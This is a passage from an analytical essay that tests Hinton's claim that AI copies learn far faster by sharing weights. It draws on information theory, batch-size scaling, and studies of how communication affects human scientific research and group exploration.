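I(world; update) ≤ I(world; examples)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Calculation can make information easier to use, but it can't add facts that were absent from the examples.

Exchanging gradients is still worthwhile because it saves computation. The receiving copy gets the finished adjustment without processing the examples. This advantage over human teaching does not show up in a count of bits, but it is the more important part of Hinton's argument.

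Engineers have also found that most of the message is unnecessary. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2018), Lin, Han and colleagues sent only the largest changes and let the small ones add up until they were large enough to send. This made the messages 270 to 600 times smaller without making the trained networks less accurate. The version of DiLoCo that needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth also suggests this.

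A model's storage capacity also limits how much it can learn. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns. A model can predict such strings only by memorising them, so the improvement in its predictions shows how many bits it has stored. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

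The figure may be lower for facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 3.6 trillion bits. If it trained for 100,000 steps and each copy sent a two-byte number per weight at every step, each copy would send 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bits. The finished model would hold less than one bit for every 400,000 that a single copy sent. Some of the other bits helped the training, since later steps build on earlier ones, but they are not separate pieces of knowledge.

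The same capacity gives a rough check on Hinton's claim about how much chatbots know. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) used memory experiments to estimate that an adult has learned about a billion bits of information. The trillion-weight model could hold 3,600 times as much, close to Hinton's "thousands of times more". The agreement is partly luck, because Landauer's tests covered material such as words and pictures and would have missed much of what a surgeon or an experimental physicist knows how to do. Still, it suggests that the difference in stored knowledge is much closer to thousands of times than to billions.

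### What a single reward teaches

A model learning from text gets some information from every token. Reinforcement learning usually provides much less. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If the score is only pass or fail, an attempt that took hours yields at most one bit of information.

It yields a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success rate p, the average information is

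p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a success rate of 1%, this comes to 0.08 bits. A failure was almost certain, so seeing one teaches the model very little.

If 10,000 copies each attempt a task and receive one bit of feedback, together they gain at most 10,000 bits about which attempts work. That is 1,250 bytes, about the size of 200 words of plain text. At a success rate of 1%, they gain only about 800 bits. If the model has a trillion weights, the update each copy sends still runs to trillions of bits, because it includes a number for every weight, however little the copy has learned.

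Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) avoided these huge messages in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Each worker made random changes to the network's weights, tested the result and sent the others only its score. The others knew the starting value of its random-number generator, so they could recreate the changes and calculate the same update to every weight in the network. With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated human figure to walk in about ten minutes.

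In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found further evidence by studying training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers had ample room for that, and in reinforcement learning, training such add-ons worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion weights.

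These limits apply only to the score, and an experiment usually produces much more information than that. A failed chemical synthesis, for example, also produces temperature readings, spectra and perhaps an unexpected by-product. An agent that writes down why the synthesis probably failed can give other agents far more than one bit. Distillation also avoids the limit when a suitable teacher model exists, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every token. There may be no such teacher for a question that nobody has answered.

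### How far extra copies speed up training

Even if each example contains plenty of information, 10,000 copies may not learn 10,000 times as fast as one. Averaging gradients is rather like polling. A poll of 1,000 people is much more reliable than a poll of 10, but a poll of a million is hardly better than one of 100,000, because both are very close to the right answer.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) turned this into a formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. A simplified derivation starts with g, the gradient the copies would get from unlimited examples. Its squared length, |g|², measures the signal's strength. Gradients from single examples scatter around g with a total variance of s², and averaging the gradients from B independent examples reduces that variance to s²/B.

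Let training change the weights by η times the averaged gradient, and let h measure how sharply the error curves, assuming that it curves equally in every direction. The expected fall in error is then

η|g|² − ½hη²(|g|² + s²/B)

The first term is the benefit of moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which rises with noise. The best step size is η = 1/[h(1 + N/B)], where N = s²/|g|² is the noise scale. Putting this η back into the expression gives

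fall in error = (|g|²/2h) × 1/(1 + N/B)

The part before the multiplication sign is the most progress that one step could make with a perfect gradient. If B is much smaller than N, doubling the number of examples nearly doubles the progress. At B = N, the step makes half the maximum progress, and further examples add less and less.

With N = 1,000 and 10 examples per copy, the formula gives these results.

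| Copies | Examples per step | Share of maximum progress | Speed compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90.9% | 91.8 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99.0% | 100 |

The first 100 copies speed up learning considerably, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the speed only from about 92 to 100 times that of a single copy, and no number of copies could raise it above 101 times. Each gradient is reliable only near the weights at which the copies calculated it, so they have to take a step, calculate new gradients and take another. More copies can't do the later steps in advance.

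The value of N strongly affects the result. McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for playing the video game Dota 2. If N were 10 million in the example, 10,000 copies would learn about 9,900 times as fast as one. But a single copy would make only a millionth of the maximum progress at each step, so 10,000 together would still make only about 1% of it. Extra copies are therefore most useful on tasks where each copy alone learns very slowly. Tasks with sparse or unreliable rewards are often like this, because their gradients tend to be noisy.

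Later work has revised the estimates of how many examples are worth using at once. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that this number grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly at all with model size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) questioned the assumptions behind the noise scale and measured the useful batch size directly, finding that it was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. By enlarging the batches as training went on, they trained a model with a billion weights to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. Meta did something similar with the largest Llama 3 model, raising its batches from 4 million to 16 million tokens.

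The formula describes ordinary gradient descent, but most language models are trained with methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, so its numbers are approximate. It also assumes that the errors in the copies' gradients are independent, and averaging doesn't remove errors that all the copies share. But the general pattern of large gains at first and small ones later has held up.

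### What the copies can still cover

Having many copies study different material is still an advantage. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 5,000 times as much.

Sharing made that possible. Meta reported that the training took 30.84 million processor-hours, or about 3,500 years for a single processor, even if the model had fitted on it. Up to 16,000 processors worked together and finished within months. The training batches were far enough below the maximum useful size for most of the added processors to contribute.

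People learn more from each word than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words. Llama 3 was trained on over 100,000 times as many, but it doesn't have 100,000 times a teenager's knowledge. It does have some knowledge of far more subjects than any person has time to study, which could help with research problems that cross several fields.

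Hinton expects the advantage to grow when AI agents act in the physical world. He told Mitchell that a computer can run through stored images much faster than a person can look at them, but that an agent can't speed up real events. If an experiment takes a day, one copy gets one result a day however fast it thinks, while 10,000 copies with enough equipment can get 10,000 results a day and share them.

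A human research organisation with 10,000 laboratories could also run that many experiments. The difference would be in how long its scientists took to learn the results. If each result took 150 words to describe, the full set would run to 1.5 million words, which would take a scientist 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Every scientist who wanted to know all the results would have to spend those 100 hours, and by then the laboratories would have produced many more.

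The reports would come to about 2 million tokens. A system that read 10,000 tokens a second would finish them in a little over three minutes, about 1,800 times as fast as the scientist. They might not all fit in the model's context at once, but they would take up only about 9 megabytes as plain text, so the copies could share a day's results without exchanging any weights.

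## What slow communication costs human research

No scientist has time to read everything that other laboratories report, so scientists follow a small part of it, specialise to keep that part manageable, and rely on colleagues for the rest. The premise about human science is that these workarounds hold research back so much that faster communication would raise output by a large factor. Economists and sociologists have studied these effects directly. They have also used a war, a computer network and several changes in the rules for sharing data and materials to compare scientists who could easily learn from others with similar scientists who could not.

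### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008) observes in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. As knowledge builds up, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. They can study for longer. They can also learn a narrower field and work with others who know the rest, as the inventors of the microprocessor did. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who did.

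Jones looked for both responses in 2.9 million US patents from 1963 to 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors on a public records website. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first appeared in the data between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields from one patent to the next. Teams grew in all 36 technology categories Jones examined, and the other two trends appeared in most of them.

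He also compared fields. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this tree of citations was larger, teams were larger and inventors changed fields less often. But inventors in all fields got their first patents at nearly the same age, about 29, even though teams averaged 2.91 inventors for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices.

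Jones explains this by the way people choose careers. If one field required many more years of study for the same reward, fewer people would enter it. In his model, the cost of an inventor's education is

E = (b·D)^ε

where b is the breadth of what the inventor learns, D is the depth of knowledge in the field, and ε is a positive number. If D doubles and inventors spend no more on education, b has to halve. Narrower inventors have fewer facts and methods to combine, so each has fewer ideas.

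The patent data fit this account but don't prove it. Jones warns that the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample, and teams could also grow for other reasons, such as the cost of equipment. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It argues that when research spending rises without faster progress, the cause may be harder problems, but it may also be badly run scientific institutions wasting the extra money. But waste alone would not explain why inventors specialise more in fields with more to learn.

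Faster learning could make an inventor's career roughly 1.3 times as long. An inventor who starts at 29 and works until 65 has 36 productive years, and removing all the training after the age of 18 would add 11. Any much larger gain would have to come from breadth, as if one person had known everything that Hoff, Mazor and Faggin knew between them. A language model trained on papers from every field already has some of this breadth, but it comes from the training data rather than from copies exchanging new discoveries.

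### Coordination costs

Specialists have to coordinate their work. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs, 10 form 45 and 100 form 4,950. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks used this formula to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If every pair had to talk for half an hour a week, each member of a team of 10 would spend 4.5 hours a week talking, and each member of a team of 81 would spend 40 hours, a full working week.

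Organisations avoid most of these conversations by using managers, rules and written reports. A report saves the writer from explaining the same thing to everyone, but each reader still has to spend time reading it.

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, set the benefits of specialising against such costs. In their model, a team of n people divides up a fixed range of tasks, so that in a larger team each member has fewer tasks and more time to become good at them. Output per member is

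y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising, H is the general knowledge available, and C is the cost of coordination per member. A team should grow until a further member would add as much to C as to B.

One of their examples is children's medicine. A doctor who treated only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Specialists are therefore more common for diseases that take a lot of knowledge to treat, such as cancer. By the same reasoning, specialisation should increase as knowledge grows, which matches Jones's patent data.

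The model can also show how much a team would gain from easier communication. In Becker and Murphy's worked example, B is proportional to n^θ, where θ measures how much concentrating on fewer tasks raises skill. The table below uses invented numbers, with B = 10·n^θ and a cost c to each member for every other member of the team.

| Cost c | Best team size if θ = 0.5 | Output per member | Best team size if θ = 0.1 | Output per member |
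|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 250 | 13 | 11.7 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 167 | 15.0 |

If communication took a hundredth of the effort, each member would be almost 100 times as productive if θ is 0.5, but only 1.5 times as productive if θ is 0.1. The theory allows either a large gain or a small one, so its size has to be measured.

Communication is also only part of C, the coordination costs. Becker and Murphy include the problems caused by members who shirk when they get a small share of the output, and by specialists who demand more money once the others depend on them. Faster messages wouldn't remove either problem. Copies of a single model might have fewer of these conflicts, but they would still have to make their separate pieces of work fit together.

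### Tacit knowledge

Some of what scientists know never gets into their reports. Tacit knowledge is what people can use but can't fully put into words, or don't realise they should mention.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed British laboratories as they tried to copy a new type of gas laser from Canada. No laboratory succeeded using published information alone, or when its informant was a go-between who had not built a working laser. Those that succeeded had been in contact, usually for a long time, with people who had built one, but even this did not guarantee success.

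*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and for about 20 years nobody in the West could repeat their results. A group in Glasgow managed it only after scientists from the two laboratories had worked side by side. One of the many details that mattered was how much grease to put on the thread that held the crystal. A Russian physicist sometimes got the amount right by rubbing the thread against his own skin, a step that people wouldn't usually include in a paper.

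These are case studies, so they can't show how often tacit knowledge delays research or by how much. The deaths of leading scientists give a rough measure, because a death removes whatever the person knew but had not passed on. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output then showed a lasting decline of 5 to 8%. Output fell more for co-authors who worked on similar topics, which suggests that they lost the scientist's ideas and not only help with grants or introductions.

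Researchers who use shared data may also need to contact the people who collected it. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (Dorantes-Gilardi et al., 2025) found that, on average, 59.6% of the papers using a biobank, a store of human samples and related data, had a co-author from the biobank. Users may have needed the co-author's knowledge, but some biobanks may have required co-authorship in return for access.

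AI systems could do better than people here. A research agent working on a computer can save every command it runs, including the ones it would not have thought to mention. Merging models' weights might also pass on a skill that no agent could describe. Neither method would capture a physical detail, such as the grease on a thread, unless a sensor had recorded it.

### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War split most of the scientific world into two camps, with Britain, France and later the United States on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Journals from the other camp arrived after long delays, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

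*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) covers 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930. After the First World War began in 1914, the share of their references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to references to work from home. References to the enemy camp's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately. The scientists had probably not heard of the new work, because a refusal to cite enemies would have reduced references to older papers too.

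The main comparison is between fields that had depended on the other camp's research and fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to leading research were to work from the other camp, mostly from Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Physicists in Italy, who had depended on the other camp more than almost anyone, published 55% fewer papers than they would have in a field that relied only on leading research from home.

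In fields that depended on the other camp as much as American biochemistry did, scientists also became less likely to write a paper worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination. The estimated drop was about as large as the entire pre-war chance of writing one, but this estimate is less certain than the one for publications because such papers are very rare.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether several other wartime disruptions could explain their result. They compared scientists in the same broad field, camp and year, left out chemists because many had worked on weapons, and checked more than 6,500 obituaries to see whether the affected scientists had died in greater numbers. The result held each time. But the war also ended visits, letters and conferences while it delayed journals, so the study can't separate the value of reading papers from the value of talking to their authors.

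Most of the damage came from losing access to a small part of the literature. Dependence on the top 1% of papers from abroad reduced output at least twice as much as the same dependence on the top 3%. If this pattern is general, a group that shares everything may gain little over one that shares only its best results. But those results are hard to recognise early. The study identified the top 1% using almost a century of later citations, which scientists in 1914 did not have and research agents will not have for new results.

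References to the other camp's work began to recover after 1919, but the scientists who had depended on that work still had not regained their relative output by 1930.

### A network for universities

The spread of email provides a natural experiment with a smaller change in communication, because researchers could already telephone, write and meet. Bitnet, an early computer network that carried messages, mailing lists and files, connected three American universities in 1981 and several hundred by 1990. The directors of university computing centres decided when to join, so the timing probably had little to do with how a university's research was going.

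Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied whether universities collaborated more after joining Bitnet, an early computer network. Using papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991, they examined every possible pair of 270 universities and compared pairs in which both had joined with pairs in which one or both had not. Once both were connected, they became about 40 to 50% more likely to publish together in a given year.

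The gains went mainly to middle-ranked universities, which began to work more with top universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb think the network may have helped them divide up projects, with one university running an expensive experiment and another analysing the data. Pairs of top and middle-ranked universities also gained more if they were close together, although email saves more time over long distances. This suggests email worked best for people who could also meet.

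More joint papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. The number of papers in the seven journals didn't rise as the network grew, so the study could show that researchers worked together more often, but not that they achieved more.

Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, came closer to measuring output by comparing patenting around universities that had joined Bitnet with patenting around those that joined later. Joining led to about 0.3 more university patents a year for every 100,000 people living nearby. New teams accounted for most of the increase, and all of it came from universities outside big cities, where useful colleagues were harder to find. Company inventors without access to the network showed no change, so a general local boom is an unlikely explanation.

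However, the average patent received fewer citations than before, and the new patents were more similar to existing ones. Total citations rose because there were more patents. Wernsdorf and colleagues also cite a study by Forman and van Zeebroeck (2012), which found that basic internet access did not make inventors in firms more productive. They suggest that Bitnet reduced communication costs more than the later connections did.

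### Access to materials and data

To build on a discovery, scientists often need more than the written result. In biology, another laboratory may need the same cells, mice or gene data. When access to one of these changes, researchers can see what happens to later work on it.

Biological resource centres keep and distribute cells and microbes. In *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern (2007) argue that researchers without access to these materials have to repeat earlier work. Scientists tend to deposit materials that are already important, so citation counts alone could not show the effect of deposit. As ZEW's *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* explains, Furman and Stern therefore studied collections that had moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to any new interest in them. They compared citations to the original papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers,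 and found that deposit increased later use of the research. Stern told MIT News that easy access to materials lowers the cost of the next generation of results and makes them more precise. Part of the benefit therefore comes from certainty about what the material is. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* also stresses that collections give different laboratories access to identical strains.

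Gene data provide a clearer estimate. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to read human DNA and published its draft in 2001. Academics could use the data for research, but Celera restricted redistribution and charged for commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had read it too, by 2003 at the latest. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared nearly 1,700 genes that only Celera had read with genes that were already public. The restrictions reduced later research and the development of products such as genetic tests by about 20 to 30%, and the affected genes still lagged after they became public.

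This measures the loss for particular genes, not for genetics as a whole. If a researcher avoided a restricted gene and made a discovery about another one, the comparison would count a loss for the first gene and a gain for the second, so the overall loss would be smaller than 20 to 30%. Ownership also doesn't always slow research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found no important difference in later work on average.

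Access to research tools can affect who does research and what they study. DuPont held rights to mice engineered to be prone to cancer and to a method for switching off genes in chosen tissues. Academics who wanted to use them had to accept DuPont's conditions until the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms in 1998 and 1999. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared citations to papers on the affected mice with citations to papers on other engineered mice, and found that follow-on research increased after the agreements. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions new to these mice, and the research covered more varied topics. The easier terms did not lead researchers to create fewer new engineered mice.

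Better access increased variety in this case, whereas averaging the weights of AI copies reduces it. The agreements gave people with different backgrounds the same tool and left them free to choose their own questions.

### When more contact doesn't help

Easier communication also changes how people organise their work, and the new arrangement can be worse for some kinds of discovery. Two studies have examined this by measuring how often a paper displaces the work it builds on. The measure is

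D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A high value means that later scientists treated the paper as a new starting point. A low one means that they saw it as a development of earlier work.

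Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, applied this measure to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. As team size rose from 1 to 50 people, papers fell by about 70 percentile points in the ranking by D. Large teams' papers tended to build on recent, popular ideas and get more citations. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to gain recognition. The pattern also held when the same people worked in teams of different sizes.

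*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, by Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), found a smaller effect of distance in 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a D above zero was 28% when all the authors were in the same city and 22% when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. Members of remote teams were also more likely to do technical work, such as running experiments and analysing data, and less likely to help conceive the research. This resembles the division of labour that Agrawal and Goldfarb suspect Bitnet encouraged.

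Neither study assigned people to teams at random, and a project that needs 50 people may be the kind that develops an existing idea. Missing data can also distort the measure. If a database has no record of a paper's references, B and R are both zero and the paper scores 1, the highest possible value, whatever its merit. Development is also useful, because a field whose researchers proposed new starting points without testing them would make little progress.

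It is also unclear how far these results apply to AI. Remote teams may do worse because video calls and email convey less than a conversation in the same room, and direct sharing might solve that problem. Small teams may do better because fewer people have to agree before they try something odd. Faster sharing would not remove the need for agreement, and could make agreement harder by bringing more agents into every decision. Experiments with artificial networks of problem solvers can test the effects of faster sharing with fewer confounding factors than studies of publication records.

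### From measured effects to near-free sharing

The measured effects on output are substantial but far smaller than the thousandfold figures in Hinton's comparisons. Dividing output with better access by output with worse access makes them easier to compare. Losing access to leading foreign research reduced American biochemists' output by a third relative to biologists', a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for Italian physicists is 2.2. It is 1.25 to 1.4 for research on the genes affected by Celera's restrictions, and 1.05 to 1.09 for the death of an eminent co-author.

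None of these ratios is the collective gain G, which compares sharing with no sharing at all. Even the scientists cut off by the war could still read work from their own side. The ratios also don't show what almost effortless sharing would add today, because most of them compare restricted access with ordinary access. Going from ordinary access to instant knowledge of everything useful might bring a larger or smaller gain.

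Suppose halving the cost of sharing raises output by 40%, roughly the upper figure for Celera's genes. Ten halvings would cut the cost to about a thousandth of what it was. If every halving raised output by another 40%, output would rise by a factor of 29. If each halving added half the percentage gain of the one before (40%, then 20%, then 10%), output would only roughly double. The historical evidence can test only the first halving, where the gain is the same under both assumptions.

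The gains may shrink because scientists already read the papers that matter most to them, and easier sharing would mainly add less important ones. Access may also no longer be the main obstacle. Iaria and colleagues note that the internet has made papers easy to obtain, so the main difficulty now is finding the important ones among the millions that appear every year. An AI system that reads 1,800 times as fast as a person would reduce this difficulty only if it could also judge which results deserve attention.

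Other evidence suggests that existing estimates could be too low for very capable systems. During the war, scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below the median. This is partly because they had more to lose, but it fits the idea that better researchers make more use of what others find. The studies also follow a single change for a limited time, so they can miss further discoveries that result when one arrives sooner.

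## When sharing narrows the search

Better access to other people's work usually helps scientists, but news of a result also changes what they work on next. If everyone in a group hears about the same promising result on the same day, they may all start refining it and drop other ideas, including one that would have worked better.

Researchers call refining known answers "exploitation" and searching for new ones "exploration." Sharing clearly helps with exploitation, because a good answer reaches everyone who can use it. Researchers have used simulations and laboratory games to test whether groups that share answers still explore enough.

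### Copying the best answer too soon

Suppose a laboratory wants to improve a solar cell. A new coating and a new base layer would work very well together, but either change alone makes the cell worse. If the laboratory tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never find the combination. It is stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

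In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated 100 agents working on a problem full of such traps. Each solution was a string of 20 zeros and ones, giving about a million possibilities, and each digit's contribution to the score depended on five other digits. In every round, each agent looked at the solutions of the agents it was connected to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it changed one of its own digits at random and kept the change if it improved the score.

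When all the agents can see one another, they all adopt the best starting solution in the first round. All 100 then search from that one point and soon get stuck at a local optimum near it. When agents see only their immediate neighbours, a good solution spreads slowly, while distant agents keep improving their own. The fully connected group was ahead at first, but the locally connected group found better solutions in the long run.

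These agents are much simpler than scientists, since they copy whole solutions and never work out why one is good. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports that when agents only copy, groups often do worse than the same individuals working alone, which would be a collective gain below 1. The paper's model also lets agents collaborate, using their different perspectives to find solutions they would otherwise miss. When they mostly collaborate, well-connected groups do best. In the paper's ten-round simulations, one round of collaboration before the copying began was enough for a fully connected group to beat a group arranged in a line on both its best and its average solution.

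### Giving up on a theory after bad luck

Even agents that reason correctly from the evidence can settle on an answer too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a model of scientists choosing between two theories. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) starts with four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher uses whichever treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only C and D in the table below try the new one.

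The new treatment is in fact better, but both trials happen to go slightly badly. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. A researcher who hears both results therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. D's odds fall from 1.94 (0.66/0.34) to 0.86, so D now gives the new treatment a 46% chance of being better.

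| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better, before | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by using it, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's trial, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

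Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs. He compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a group in which everyone sees everyone's results. The ring found the better treatment more often. When ten researchers compared treatments that work 50% and 50.1% of the time, the ring succeeded in about 97% of simulations and the fully connected group in about 89%. In a ring, a run of bad luck discourages only nearby researchers, and the others continue testing.

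The ring was also much slower, because good results spread slowly too. Zollman tested every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two.

In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) used the history of stomach ulcers as a real example. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The 1954 study used a stain that didn't show the bacteria well, so checking the method more carefully might have prevented the error without any limit on sharing.

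### How often sharing does this harm

Zollman's result depends on the two treatments being almost equally good. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 runs for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. The advantage disappeared when the treatment worked 52.5% of the time or more.

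Larger groups benefited less from limited sharing because they collected more data. With 100 researchers and two treatments that succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. The fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds to agree, while the ring took 1,977.

In this model, full sharing would be the obvious choice for a laboratory with 100 research agents. The laboratory could run the whole search three times, restarting the agents from their original weights each time so that they knew nothing of the earlier attempts. Human scientists couldn't do this because they can't forget what they have heard. The three attempts would take about 60 rounds in total, roughly a thirtieth of the ring's time. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all three would miss the better treatment would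 be less than one in a million.

Rosenstock and colleagues found it odd to recommend less sharing, since sharing less helps only when good data are scarce. They preferred to keep sharing data and change how researchers respond to it, for example by requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory. They still agreed with Zollman that a group needs some diversity of belief for a time, which was true in all the models they discussed. They also cautioned that nobody knows which real scientific communities the models describe.

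### What happened when people tried it

Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. Some networks passed information through the group quickly and others slowly. Contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation, groups in the fast networks did better, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow ones. People in every kind of network also had more success on average than people searching alone.

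Every player had three neighbours, so the experiment didn't test what happens when everyone sees everything. The players also decided for themselves when to copy and when to explore, and Mason and Watts think these decisions explain the result.

Brackbill and Centola (2020) set up a data science competition for *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. In every trial, groups in networks that spread information slowly found better solutions than groups in fast networks, and their members' solutions were also better on average.

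One possible explanation is the way people learn from each other. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated ten networks and could produce either result by changing the agents' copying rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, fast networks are better when members adopt the most common solution they see, and slow ones are better when members copy the best performer. A developer could choose the rule that suits the network, since AI agents can follow a fixed rule more consistently than people do.

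Partial contact can also help a group develop more than one approach. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six people developed a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. Two lines of development gave good results, and the best remedies needed products from both. In some groups everyone saw everything, while others were divided into smaller subgroups whose membership changed from time to time. The divided groups produced more varied and more complex remedies because they were more likely to develop both lines before combining them.

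How often people see each other's work also matters. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes every round, every third round, or never. Constant contact improved the average route but made the best ones worse. Groups with occasional contact did about as well on average as those in constant contact, and their best routes were about as good as those of people working alone.

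What people share also matters. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) studied 16-person networks whose members had to gather information and then propose a solution. In tightly clustered networks, where a member's contacts were mostly connected to each other, people gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. A research group might therefore benefit from publishing its data immediately and its explanations later.

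These games lasted hours at most, and the experimenters knew the answers. A research project can last years, and nobody knows in advance whether the problem has one good solution or many. In a review of the field, Zollman (2025) finds no simple relationship between a group's network and what the group comes to believe. More sharing usually helps when members already approach a problem in different ways and continue to do so, which may not be true of copies of one model.

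### Why copies have less variety to lose

Each of Zollman's simulated researchers starts with a belief chosen at random between 0 and 1. If all ten researchers in a group start below 0.5, nobody ever tries the new treatment. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of a model all start with the same randomly chosen belief, the chance is 1 in 2. No network can help copies that all start below 0.5, because they have no results to share.

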